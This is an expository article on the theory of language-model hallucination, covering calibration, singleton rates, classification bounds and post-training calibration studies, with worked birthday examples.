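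- The classifier rejects the right answer as often as the model would generate something else. With only one valid response, anything else is an error, so the average false-negative rate equals err. These examples are half the test set, so they contribute err/2.
- The classifier accepts a given wrong answer as often as the model would generate it. The test set picks one of a question's wrong answers at random, and there are at least C − 1 of them, so the average false-positive rate is at most err/(C − 1). These examples contribute at most err/(2(C − 1)).

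Adding the contributions gives an average misclassification rate of at most

(err/2) · (1 + 1/(C − 1)) = (err/2) · C/(C − 1)

Rearranging this gives the multiple-choice bound, with the average misclassification rate over thresholds in place of err_iiv(t). At least one threshold has a misclassification rate no higher than the average, so the bound holds for that threshold. The only inequality in the argument comes from questions with more than C choices. If every question has the same number of choices, the average misclassification rate and the generative error rate can each be calculated exactly from the other.

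For example, suppose a model faces two equally common yes-or-no questions and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Its generative error rate is the average of 0.1 and 0.6, or 0.35. The same threshold applies to all four answers.

| Threshold | Answers accepted | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | All four | 0.50 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | All except the wrong answer to the first question | 0.25 |
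| 0.4 to 0.6 | The right answer to the first and the wrong answer to the second | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Only the right answer to the first | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and above | None | 0.50 |

Weighting each row by the width of its range gives an average of 0.35, the same as the generative error rate. A threshold of 0.2 satisfies the bound, but one of 0.5 does not, since its misclassification rate of 0.50 is higher than 0.35. The general theorem differs in that it uses a threshold fixed in advance. Here, a high misclassification rate at one threshold does not prove that the model makes many multiple-choice errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore state the bound using the lowest misclassification rate possible for any model in a given family at any threshold. A family might be all the models that one network can produce with different parameter settings. If even the lowest rate is high, every model in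 the family must make many errors.

The calibration gap δ disappears here because any probability the model doesn't put on the right answer goes to a wrong one. In the general theorem, the model can put that probability on an abstention without making an error, and δ has to account for this. Allowing "I don't know" as a second valid response would break the proof at the step that equates the false-negative rate with the error rate.

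The factor is 1 with two choices and about 1.995 with 365. If a model spreads its probability evenly over the choices, any threshold either accepts them all or rejects them all, so the misclassification rate is 1/2 in both cases. Multiplying that rate by the factor gives 1/2 for a yes-or-no question and 364/365 for a birthday, which are exactly the error rates of a random guess. The factor approaches 2 as the number of choices grows because a random guess among many choices is almost always wrong.

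## What part does calibration play?

The valid-to-error ratio depends only on the task, so under the general bound, a model with gaps in its knowledge can avoid errors only if its calibration gap, δ, is large. If pretraining usually left δ large, the theorem would still be true but would rule out very little. An argument about the training loss suggests that δ should be small, and measurements of related quantities in real models give it some support.

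### The weather forecaster

The statistician Philip Dawid explained calibration in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days, and the same holds for every other percentage. Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Kalai and Vempala point out that a forecaster who predicts the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated.

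A weaker requirement is that the average forecast match the share of rainy days, either overall or only on days when the forecast exceeds some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a forecaster says 60% and 90% equally often. If it rains on all of the 60% days and half of the 90% days, the forecaster passes, because the average forecast and the share of rainy days are both 75%.

δ applies the threshold version to texts. Before each new text arrives from the training distribution, the model in effect makes a forecast for every possible text, since p̂(x) is the probability it gives to x coming next. Its forecasts for the texts above 1/|E| add up to p̂(A), while one of those texts actually arrives with probability p(A). How the model divides its probability among the texts in A makes no difference. In the birthday example, a model could state the birthdays of 40 familiar people three times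 as often as those of the other 40 and still have δ = 0, as long as all 80 statements had a total probability of 0.80.

A δ of zero doesn't require any knowledge either. A model that gives each of the 36,600 texts the same probability generates an error 99.5% of the time, but none of the texts exceeds the cut-off of 1/36,400, so p̂(A) and p(A) are both zero. Like the forecaster who always announces the annual average, this model even meets Dawid's full standard, because the texts it gives a probability of 1/36,600 do have that frequency on average.

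Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem measured calibration at every probability level. The newer bound uses a single threshold, which makes it stronger because discrepancies that cancel out above the threshold no longer weaken it.

### Estimating δ from samples

An auditor could estimate δ without checking any facts. The OpenAI preprint describes a procedure that uses two samples of texts, one from the training distribution and one generated by the model. The auditor computes the model's probability for each text and compares the share above 1/|E| in the two samples. If 80% of the training texts and all of the generated texts are above that threshold, δ is about 0.2. With 10,000 texts in each sample, the standard error of the difference would be about half a percentage point or less.

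The training sample should consist of texts the model hasn't seen. A model that reproduces its training set would show no gap on those texts, but it would show one on new texts from the same source.

The auditor also has to know |E|, the number of plausible errors. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, but nobody can count the plausible errors in a biography or a legal citation. Real facts can also be worded in many ways, which split the probability among them, so a model may give a fact a high total probability and still give each wording a probability below the threshold.

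### Why pretraining should make δ small

Suppose p̂(A) is 0.4 and p(A) is 0.8, so texts above the threshold turn up twice as often as the model predicts. An obvious fix is to multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s greater than 1, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues use this fix to connect δ with the training loss.

The rescaled model is

p̂ₛ(x) = s · p̂(x)/Z if x is in A

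p̂ₛ(x) = p̂(x)/Z otherwise

where Z = 1 + (s − 1) · p̂(A), and A remains the set of texts that the original model placed above the threshold. Rescaling adds log s to the log-probability of each text in A and subtracts log Z from that of every text. Since a share p(A) of training texts belongs to A, the cross-entropy becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) · log s + log(1 + (s − 1) · p̂(A))

With natural logarithms, its derivative at s = 1 is

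p̂(A) − p(A)

and the absolute value of this is δ. If the model puts too little probability above the threshold, the derivative is negative, and raising s lowers the loss. If it puts too much there, lowering s does. When δ is zero, no choice of s helps.

The best choice of s makes the probability of A exactly p(A) and lowers the loss by at least 2δ². In the example, δ is 0.4, so the loss falls by at least 0.32, and the actual reduction is 0.33. Because δ is squared, the possible reduction shrinks quickly as the model approaches calibration. The guaranteed reduction is 0.02 per text when δ is 0.1, but only 0.0002 when δ is 0.01.

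The same argument works with prompts. The probabilities for each prompt must add up to 1 separately, but s is the same for all prompts, and the derivative is still p̂(A) − p(A). Two variants of the birthday model show where the pressure leads:

- The hesitant model, which gives each familiar birthday a probability of only 0.5, has a δ of 0.4. Raising s moves the other half of the probability from wrong dates to right ones. In the limit, the loss falls by 0.55 and the error rate drops from 60% to 20%.
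- A cautious model knows the 80 birthdays. For each of the other 20 people it says "I don't know" with probability 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the 365 dates. It errs on only 0.2% of questions, and its δ is 0.198. Its abstentions are above the threshold but never occur in the training distribution, so lowering s reduces the loss, by up to 0.92. As s approaches zero the abstentions disappear, and the error rate rises from 0.2% to 20%.

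Both end up as the original birthday model. Reducing the same loss removes errors in one case and creates them in the other.

### What the argument assumes about the model

A model can reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities only if it can represent the rescaled probabilities. Kalai and colleagues therefore limit their claim to model classes powerful enough to approximate the rescaling, and they assume that training reaches a local optimum.

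The condition matters because even the model with the lowest proper loss in its class can be badly calibrated, as *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows for yes-or-no predictions. A proper loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error, has its lowest expected value when the prediction equals the true probability. The *Nature* paper cites Błasiok and his co-authors for the statement that minimising cross-entropy leads to calibration, but they stress that this is not true in general.

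The paper's counterexample uses logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. Half the data points are negative and spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half are positive and spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive is 1/2 where the two ranges overlap, 0 below the overlap and 1 above it. A smooth curve can't match these two sudden jumps. Near the right-hand end of the overlap, the best-fitting curve gives a probability of about 80%, although only half of those points are positive. Logistic regression could also predict 50% everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

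Calibration follows if no simple adjustment of the finished predictions would lower the loss. Such an adjustment might turn every prediction of 80% into 50%, for instance. Błasiok and colleagues prove that predictions are perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind helps. They also prove an approximate version for adjustments that change gradually with the prediction. If g is the most that such an adjustment can reduce the squared error, and c is a measure of miscalibration called the smooth calibration error, then

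c² ≤ g ≤ 2c

When c and g are both adapted to cross-entropy loss, they satisfy 2c² ≤ g ≤ 4c. The rescaling argument for δ has the same form, but it covers only one adjustment and one threshold.

Deep neural networks should be better calibrated than logistic regression, because a few extra layers are enough to represent a gradual adjustment. This heuristic only works if training lowers the loss on new data as well as on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers to a gap between the two losses. Developers trained those classifiers to fit small datasets almost perfectly, so a low training loss no longer implied a low loss on new images. Current models are trained on massive datasets, which keeps the two losses close.

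Rescaling is harder for language models because it changes the probabilities of whole texts, while the network computes one word's probability at a time. To make every text in A more likely, the network must adjust even the first word's probability according to how likely the finished text is to fall in A.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) analyses calibration for answers grouped by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It proves that a model's confidence in its most likely answer is calibrated if and only if no reweighting of that answer, based on the confidence, lowers the cross-entropy. It also proves that a network can carry out such a reweighting word by word with little extra computation, provided it can already estimate at every point how likely it is to end up giving that answer. The claim that pretraining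 finds all such easy improvements is still an assumption, with partial theoretical support.

To test the idea, researchers took base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained a small add-on for each to predict, from a school mathematics question alone, how the model's final answers would be distributed. Models whose answers the add-on could predict well were also better calibrated. Prediction is hardest when a model reasons step by step, because it usually cannot predict its answer before working through the problem. A small δ is therefore more plausible for a question about a birthday than for a long calculation.

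### Three ways to handle 20 unknown birthdays

The cautious model's behavior suggests that a model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. The table compares the original, calibrated birthday model with the abstaining and bluffing models and adds each model's training loss. For the 20 unfamiliar people, the calibrated model guesses every date with equal probability, the abstaining model says "I don't know", and the bluffing model names one wrong date.

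| Model | Right | Abstains | Wrong | δ | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80.1% | 0% | 19.9% | 0 | 1.18 |
| Abstaining | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.20 | Infinite |
| Bluffing | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.20 | Infinite |

Miscalibration makes it possible to avoid errors but doesn't ensure it.

Models that abstain only some of the time make fewer errors as they abstain more, but their calibration worsens. If a model abstains half the time about the 20 unfamiliar people and guesses otherwise, its error rate is about 10% and its δ is 0.10. Each percentage point of error avoided this way adds about 0.01 to δ, which lowers the theorem's bound by about one percentage point. The training loss rises slowly at first, from 1.18 to 1.32 at 50% abstention, and then more steeply, to 2.10 for the cautious model, which abstains 99% of the time.

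A model that puts 99% of its probability on a single wrong date has the same cross-entropy, 2.10, as one that puts 99% on abstaining, because the loss depends only on how much probability remains for the right date. When neither the abstention nor the wrong date occurs in the training text, cross-entropy does not favor abstaining over giving the wrong date.

The OpenAI preprint concludes that language models that do not err must be miscalibrated. This holds for facts that the model has no way of learning, but not in general, because a perfect copy of the training distribution is calibrated and makes no errors. An error-free model is easy to build if it doesn't have to be calibrated. The preprint's example combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it responds "I don't know" to any question they can't answer.

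According to *Nature*'s version, aligned models, those whose post-training has succeeded, should not hallucinate and "hence should be poorly calibrated". The abstaining model is still perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense, since it is certain only when it is right and otherwise admits that it doesn't know. Its δ is 0.20 because the training text always gives a date. If the people who wrote that text had written "I don't know" for those same 20 birthdays, the same model would have a δ of zero.

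### Measurements before and after post-training

Published studies of calibration mostly compare a model's confidence in its answers with how often those answers are right. None of the studies below measures δ.

The best-known evidence is a pair of histograms from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which the hallucination preprint reprints. They compare GPT-4's probabilities for the options A, B, C and D on multiple-choice questions with how often those options were correct. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. Kalai and Vempala, who had reprinted the histograms earlier, warned that they show calibration on a multiple-choice test rather than in generated text. The multiple-choice bound also has no calibration term for questions with exactly one valid response, so δ isn't needed for the kind of question these histograms cover.

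More recent models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models whose developers have released both a base and a post-trained version. They used MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and recorded each model's probability for every option. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sorted the probabilities into ten bands and averaged the differences between average confidence and accuracy in each band, giving more weight to fuller bands. They tested the post-trained versions twice, once with the plain prompt they used for the base models and once in the usual chat format.

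| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22, even though average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. Most of the increase in error came from post-training itself and only a little from the chat format. The increase ranged from twofold in the larger Llama model to sevenfold in the smaller Gemma model.

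Nakkiran and his co-authors used open-ended questions, which are closer to the situation in the theorem. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers from the model's own probabilities and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was correct. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. On one set of mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen3-8B had calibration errors of 0.02 and 0.03 when answering in a phrase or a sentence. The post-trained version's error reached 0.95 in one answer style, which means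 it kept giving the same answer and was almost always wrong.

Leaving aside differences in wording, δ can't exceed this measure, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, if the training distribution always gives the correct answer and only the model's most probable answer to each question can be above the threshold. The results for base models are therefore indirect evidence that δ is small for short answers. The connection weakens when several answers to a question are above the threshold, which can easily happen when the threshold is as low as 1/364.

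The theory also predicts that calibration depends more on the choice of loss than on the stage of training. Nakkiran and colleagues checked this on three related versions of a Mistral model. The first was the base model, the second was the base model trained further on example conversations using cross-entropy, and the third was the second trained further on people's preferences between pairs of answers, using a different objective. The first two were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers took a Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it further in three ways on the same data. Training on examples with cross-entropy lowered the average calibration error to 0.034. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only because accuracy went up.

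Cross-entropy doesn't always preserve calibration. According to *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), training on example instructions can make models worse calibrated on multiple-choice questions in other languages. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct next word slightly below 1, reduced the calibration error for every combination of model and training data in the study. The worse calibration in other languages is consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on the kind of text for which training has lowered the loss. A small δ on the training distribution is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

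The wording of a question can affect a model's answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions. Combining answers across paraphrases hardly improved the base model's calibration, which suggests that the model was already well calibrated on each wording. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording.

The overconfidence in these studies looks more like the bluffing model than the abstaining one, but the tests could hardly have shown anything else. A question with the options A to D doesn't let a model answer "I don't know". The open-ended experiments counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer, so a model that consistently abstained would count as confident and wrong. The GPT-4 histograms show a loss of calibration after post-training. Kalai and Vempala read them as a sign that post-training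 reduces hallucination at the expense of calibration, but evidence that hallucination fell has to come from counting the errors and abstentions in what the models write.

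## In what sense does hallucination become an ordinary learning error?

A base model's generative error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate when the calibration gap and the valid-to-error ratio are both small. Anything that makes valid texts hard to tell from errors therefore sets a minimum rate of generated errors. Kalai and colleagues use this result to group hallucinations, along with misspellings and miscounts, by causes that learning theorists had already identified for classifier errors.

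Learning theorists split a classifier's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error rate of the best classifier in the family the learner can choose from, such as all straight lines. Estimation error is the error the learner adds by choosing from limited data. A lookup table could hold everyone's birthday, so it has no approximation error, but a learner that has never seen a particular birthday has to guess that entry, which leads to estimation error. Even the best straight line separates a circular region from its surroundings poorly, so its approximation error is large.

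The classification bound gives a minimum rate of generation errors, and a model's actual rate can be much higher. Suppose a model gives each of the 100 people in the birthday example two dates, the right one and one wrong one, with equal probability. Its threshold classifier accepts all 100 true statements and only 100 of the 36,400 errors, so its misclassification rate is 0.14%. Its δ is zero, yet it gives a wrong date half the time. Pretraining ought to correct such a model, because its training loss would be needlessly high, but the classification bound doesn't rule it out. The reduction alone therefore explains why models get unseen birthdays wrong, but not why they spell well.

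### Too little data

The OpenAI preprint "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that in May 2025 the language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts, although it had been told to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

The arbitrary-facts setting models questions like this one. Each prompt c has a set R_c of candidate answers, such as the 365 dates. The correct answer, a_c, is drawn uniformly at random from R_c, independently for each prompt. The training distribution gives the correct answer with probability α_c and "I don't know" the rest of the time. Both responses are valid, and all the other candidates are errors. Each answer has only one written form, which a fixed date format can guarantee.

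If people's birthdays are drawn independently, there is no pattern to learn. A standard measure of how much data a family of classifiers needs is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. With one statement of a birthday for each of 100 people, every combination of "valid" and "error" is possible, because each person could have been born on the stated date or on another. The dimension is therefore at least 100. Both the dimension and the number of examples a learner needs grow with the number of people.

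The missing mass is the probability that a new example from the training distribution answers a prompt that the training data never answered. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it using only the examples that occur once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

Suppose ten training examples give Ann's birthday four times, Ben's three times, and Cara's, Dev's and Eli's once each. An example removed at random has a 30% chance of being about Cara, Dev or Eli, in which case the other nine contain nothing about that person. Drawing a new example after these ten is almost the same as drawing the removed one after the other nine, so a new example should be about an unfamiliar person about 30% of the time. This estimate is rough with only ten examples, but the method becomes accurate as the number grows.

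The singleton rate, sr, adapts this estimate to data with abstentions. It is the number of prompts answered exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Examples with the response "I don't know" count towards N but not as answers.

Kalai and colleagues use what they call the "key trick" to get from the singleton rate to a bound on errors. Nothing in the training data depends on the answers to unseen prompts, so the trained model cannot depend on them either. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training, when the classifier has already accepted or rejected every date for every unfamiliar person. As shown earlier, its expected misclassification rate for a uniformly drawn birthday is then 1/2, whichever dates it accepts.

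Unseen prompts therefore add at least half the missing mass to the expected misclassification rate. The reduction doubles this lower bound to the full missing mass, which is close to the singleton rate.

That is an average, and a classifier could do better by luck. If a single unseen prompt accounted for most of the missing mass, one lucky draw could push the misclassification rate far below its average. But a prompt that common would almost certainly have appeared in training. The proof shows that, with high probability, no unseen prompt has a probability of appearing with an answer much above (ln N)/N. The misclassification rate therefore depends on many independent draws, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out.

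Putting these steps into the bound with prompts gives the arbitrary-facts bound. For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99% over the answers and the training data,

err ≥ sr − 2/min |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 appears because each prompt has two valid responses, the correct answer and an abstention. The term with N accounts for both chance and the uncertainty in Turing's estimate. For birthdays, the first correction is 2/364, or about 0.0055, and the second depends heavily on the amount of data. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20%.

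| Training examples (N) | Correction for N | Floor on the error rate, less δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

For 10,000 examples, the bound is uninformative because subtracting the correction of 0.90 from 0.20 gives a negative number. Much of that correction comes from simplifications in the proof. Keeping the supplement's intermediate expressions reduces it to about 0.25, which still exceeds 0.20, and raises the lower bound for 100 million examples from 18% to 19%. N is the number of examples of the kind of question under study, not the number of words of text. For a type of fact that appears only a few thousand times in the training data, the theorem therefore guarantees no minimum error rate, though the reasoning behind it still suggests a rate near the singleton rate.

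The floor could not be much higher. Kalai and colleagues also show that their memorising model, which guesses evenly on prompts the data never answer, has an error rate of at most

sr − sr/(max |E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

again with a probability of at least 99%. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, this comes to 20.1%. The best calibrated model is thus somewhere between 18.0% and 20.1%.

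The singleton rate varies with the kind of fact. Country capitals and celebrity birthdays appear many times in training text, so their singleton rates are essentially zero and the bound is uninformative, which is consistent with models rarely getting them wrong. But an obituary may be the only published source for a person's dates, and the minutes of a town meeting may record details that appear nowhere else. In a hypothetical example from Kalai and Vempala, half of all posts about who ate what for lunch occur only once, so a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes.

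Collecting more text doesn't necessarily help. It turns some singletons into repeated facts, but it also adds new singletons. Kalai and Vempala point out that in data following a power law, where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the dataset grows. Developers also work to remove duplicate documents.

Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't help much either. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis contradicts what they call a natural conjecture, that clean data with plenty of abstentions would remove most hallucinations. In the arbitrary-facts setting, this is because people's abstentions are unrelated to which facts are missing from the model's training data. If someone writes "I don't know when Ann was born", that gives no information about whether Ann's birthday appears elsewhere in the data. A calibrated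 model therefore abstains just as often about birthdays that appear in its training data as about those that don't.

### A poor model

Even unlimited data won't help if no model of the chosen kind can separate valid responses from errors. Let opt(G) be the lowest misclassification rate in G, the family of threshold classifiers that one kind of language model can produce with any parameters and any threshold. The bound with prompts then gives

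err ≥ 2 · opt(G) − max |V_c| / min |E_c| − δ

If opt(G) is 0.3, then, up to small corrections, every model in the family generates errors at least 60% of the time, no matter how its developers trained it.

OpenAI's preprint applies this to trigram models, which dominated language modelling in the 1980s and 1990s. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two words. One example uses two equally common prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of".

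The valid continuation is "her mind" for the first prompt, about a woman, and "his mind" for the second, about a man, and each is an error after the other prompt. A trigram model conditions only on the previous two words, which are "out of" in both prompts, so it gives "her mind" the same probability after either one. Any threshold therefore accepts "her mind" for both prompts or rejects it for both, and one of those two decisions is wrong. The same is true of "his mind", so the misclassification rate is exactly 1/2, whatever the parameters or the threshold.

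Each prompt has only one wrong completion, so the general bound is useless here, but the multiple-choice bound gives a generative error rate of at least 2 × (1 − 1/2) × 1/2, or 1/2. We can also calculate the rate directly. If the model writes "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first prompt and q after the second, so its average error rate is 1/2 for every q.

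A longer window would solve the problem if it included the previous eight words instead of two, because it would then contain "She" or "He". But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible two-word contexts and about 4 × 10³⁷ eight-word contexts, nearly all of which would never occur in any training set. The longer window therefore lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error. Transformers avoid much of this increase by sharing what they learn between similar contexts instead of treating each one separately.

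The bound covers errors of any kind, so it does not show that trigram models hallucinate. Writing "out of his mind" after "She" is an error of grammar and sense, not an invented fact. Kalai and Vempala note that trigram models are naturally calibrated from one word to the next, but that hallucination was never much of a problem for them because they mostly produced gibberish.

Letter counting is a more recent example of a model that suits its task badly. In ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when the authors of the OpenAI preprint asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give just the number. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, counted letters reliably. It spelled the word out and checked each letter in turn. (In the passage that the preprint quotes,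 R1 left out one of the four Es, which made no difference to the number of Ds.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that R1 is a better model than V3 for counting letters, assuming that the two had similar training data. Writing the letters separately helps because tokens hide them, but the instruction to give only a number discouraged V3 from doing this. The comparison makes the diagnosis plausible, but it doesn't apply the theorem, since nobody calculated opt(G) for either model.

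References to books and articles are harder to classify. Most titles appear many times, on personal websites, CVs and indexes and in other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that three chatbots, when asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different wrong titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, though he completed it in 2001.

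Kalai and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict the arbitrary-facts bound, which is only a lower bound, and suggest that poor representations could be the cause. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database compiled from the same training text would. Kalai and Vempala had earlier suggested limited capacity as a cause, since a network's parameters must also encode much besides article titles. They saw this as a reason to let models consult a database.

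The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on elimination. A classifier's error is by definition the sum of approximation and estimation error, so any mistake that one doesn't explain will seem to belong to the other. Measuring opt(G), or at least comparing models that differ only in how they represent titles, would provide better evidence. Training may also have failed to find the right parameters even though the network could represent the titles well. The preprint counts this as a poor model too, but opt(G) would then be low and the family bound would not explain the errors.

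### Computation, changed inputs and false training text

Some questions have answers that the training data determine but no practical computation can find. The OpenAI preprint illustrates this with two people who use a shared secret key to encrypt messages. Each prompt is a request to decrypt a ciphertext, and the response in the training distribution is always the correct message, which is uniformly random. "I don't know" would also be a valid response.

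In a secure system, nobody without the key can efficiently tell a ciphertext's real message from a random one. That is exactly the is-it-valid problem for this task. The preprint says that a classifier β-breaks the system if its misclassification rate is at most (1 − β)/2, so β measures how much better it does than a coin toss. If the model's threshold classifier does not β-break the system, the reduction gives

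err ≥ 1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ

where |M| is the number of possible messages. For messages of twenty random letters, the ratio is negligible. If the classifier's misclassification rate stays above 49.5%, so that β is 0.01, a calibrated model will give a wrong decryption at least 99% of the time.

Birthdays and ciphertexts lead to nearly the same bound for different reasons. No amount of computing power will reveal a birthday that isn't in the data. But given enough pairs of messages and ciphertexts, someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible key until one fitted them all. The ciphertext bound also assumes that the encryption system is secure, while the birthday bound needs no such assumption.

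The preprint deals with two further causes informally. One is distribution shift, a change between the examples a learner trains on and those it meets later. The theorem uses a single distribution of prompts, μ, for both training and testing, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of question. The preprint's example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which it suggests may be unlikely in the training data. This is an odd choice because the riddle is old. A clearer case is Kalai and Vempala's prompt about "the 15 Elves of San Salami", which asks for the names of characters who don't exist, so no list of names could complete it truthfully. A model that has seen few such prompts may supply fifteen names anyway. The preprint says letter counting may also involve some distribution shift, but gives more weight to poor model fit because reasoning models can count letters.

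The other cause is false statements in the training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which models learn to repeat. A classifier trained on wrong labels also learns the wrong thing, and the parallel is so close that the preprint offers no theorem for this case. Repetition in the training text makes a model more likely to reproduce a misconception, even though it helps the model get true facts such as birthdays right. Post-training reduces some of these repeated falsehoods.

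Kalai and Vempala compare the assumption of error-free training text to a standard practice in the study of classification. To show that a task is hard, theorists look for a lower bound that holds without label noise, because if the task is hard even when every label is correct, labeling errors can't explain the difficulty.

### Learning without labelled errors

The analogy with classification has a weak point because pretraining provides no labelled errors. Theorems about learners that have labels might therefore seem irrelevant to pretraining.

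Any lower bound on the error rate that holds when a learner receives labelled errors also holds when it doesn't, because a learner that receives them can ignore them. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, missing labels make the task "doubly hard", but some errors would be inevitable even with labels.

Positive results do not carry over in the same way. A theorem showing that a supervised learner will succeed after a certain number of labelled examples does not guarantee that pretraining will succeed.

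The birthday example shows how little a few labelled errors would help. Suppose the labelled data include one wrong date for a person whose real birthday is missing. A classifier can reject that date and accept the other 364, which are the right date and the 363 remaining errors. Its misclassification rate for this person is then 363/728, or 0.499, instead of 0.5. A language model with the same information would still guess wrong 363 times in 364.

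With 182 labelled wrong dates, the classifier's error rate would fall to 0.25, but a model guessing evenly among the remaining 183 dates would still be wrong 99.5% of the time. Labels can therefore help a classifier much more than they help a generator. A lower bound derived from a learner that has these labels still holds, but it may be far below the error rate of an actual language model.

A learner can also generate labeled random errors itself. If it knows what birthday statements look like, it can pair an unfamiliar name with a random date and label the result an error, and it will be right 364 times out of 365. Much the same holds for ciphertexts and random messages. Pretraining lacks information about particular falsehoods that look true, such as the model's own mistakes, which a person could supply by checking the model's output. The OpenAI preprint cites a 2018 algorithm by Steve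 Hanneke, Kalai and two co-authors that queries a person or other judge about whether particular texts are valid and uses the replies to train a model with as few hallucinations as possible. The algorithm needs only a reasonable amount of data but too much computation to be practical.

The comparison with a supervised learner isn't needed for two of the causes. The proof of the arbitrary-facts bound applies directly to an algorithm that sees only samples from the training distribution. And opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate of any classifier in the family, so a learner choosing from that family couldn't do better even with a correct label for every possible text.

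### Objections to calling the errors ordinary

In *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, Russ Abbott objects that the lack of true-or-false labels is already the whole explanation for hallucination. He argues that developers train language models to produce fluent language, so there is no reason to expect the models to tell valid statements from invalid ones. He compares them to a 3D printer that makes beautifully detailed objects but that nobody would expect to judge whether an object is fit for its purpose.

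Abbott is right that the training objective contains no term for truth, and the reduction doesn't assume one. But the lack of such a term doesn't explain the pattern of errors. Country capitals and obscure birthdays both come without truth labels, yet models rarely get the capitals wrong, because capitals appear in the text far more often. Abbott's long quotation from OpenAI's post also omits its sentence about errors being inevitable even with labels, which is the closest thing to a reply to his argument.

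A more technical difficulty concerns generalization, which means doing as well on new examples as on the training set. In most of machine learning, a small gap between training and test performance is a sign of success. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* that a model can have a small gap and still fail when the facts are arbitrary. They consider a list of plausible claims, of which a random few are true, and suppose that the training data contain every true one. A model has to score the true claims higher than the rest. Since no pattern separates the true claims from the rest, it can only do this by remembering which ones were in the training data.

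If the scores for true and false claims have the same distribution, no threshold can separate them. Xu and colleagues therefore describe hallucination in this setting as an "unwanted generalization" of confidence from facts the model has seen to falsehoods it hasn't. They then add rules from which some facts follow, and divide what a model retains from its data into three parts: the rules, the arbitrary facts that the rules don't determine, and a residue that records which examples were in the training set. Discouraging memorization, a standard way to improve generalization, is sensible when it removes only the residue. When it also removes arbitrary facts, the model can learn every rule, perform almost the same on training examples and new ones, and still be unable to tell a real birthday from an invented one.

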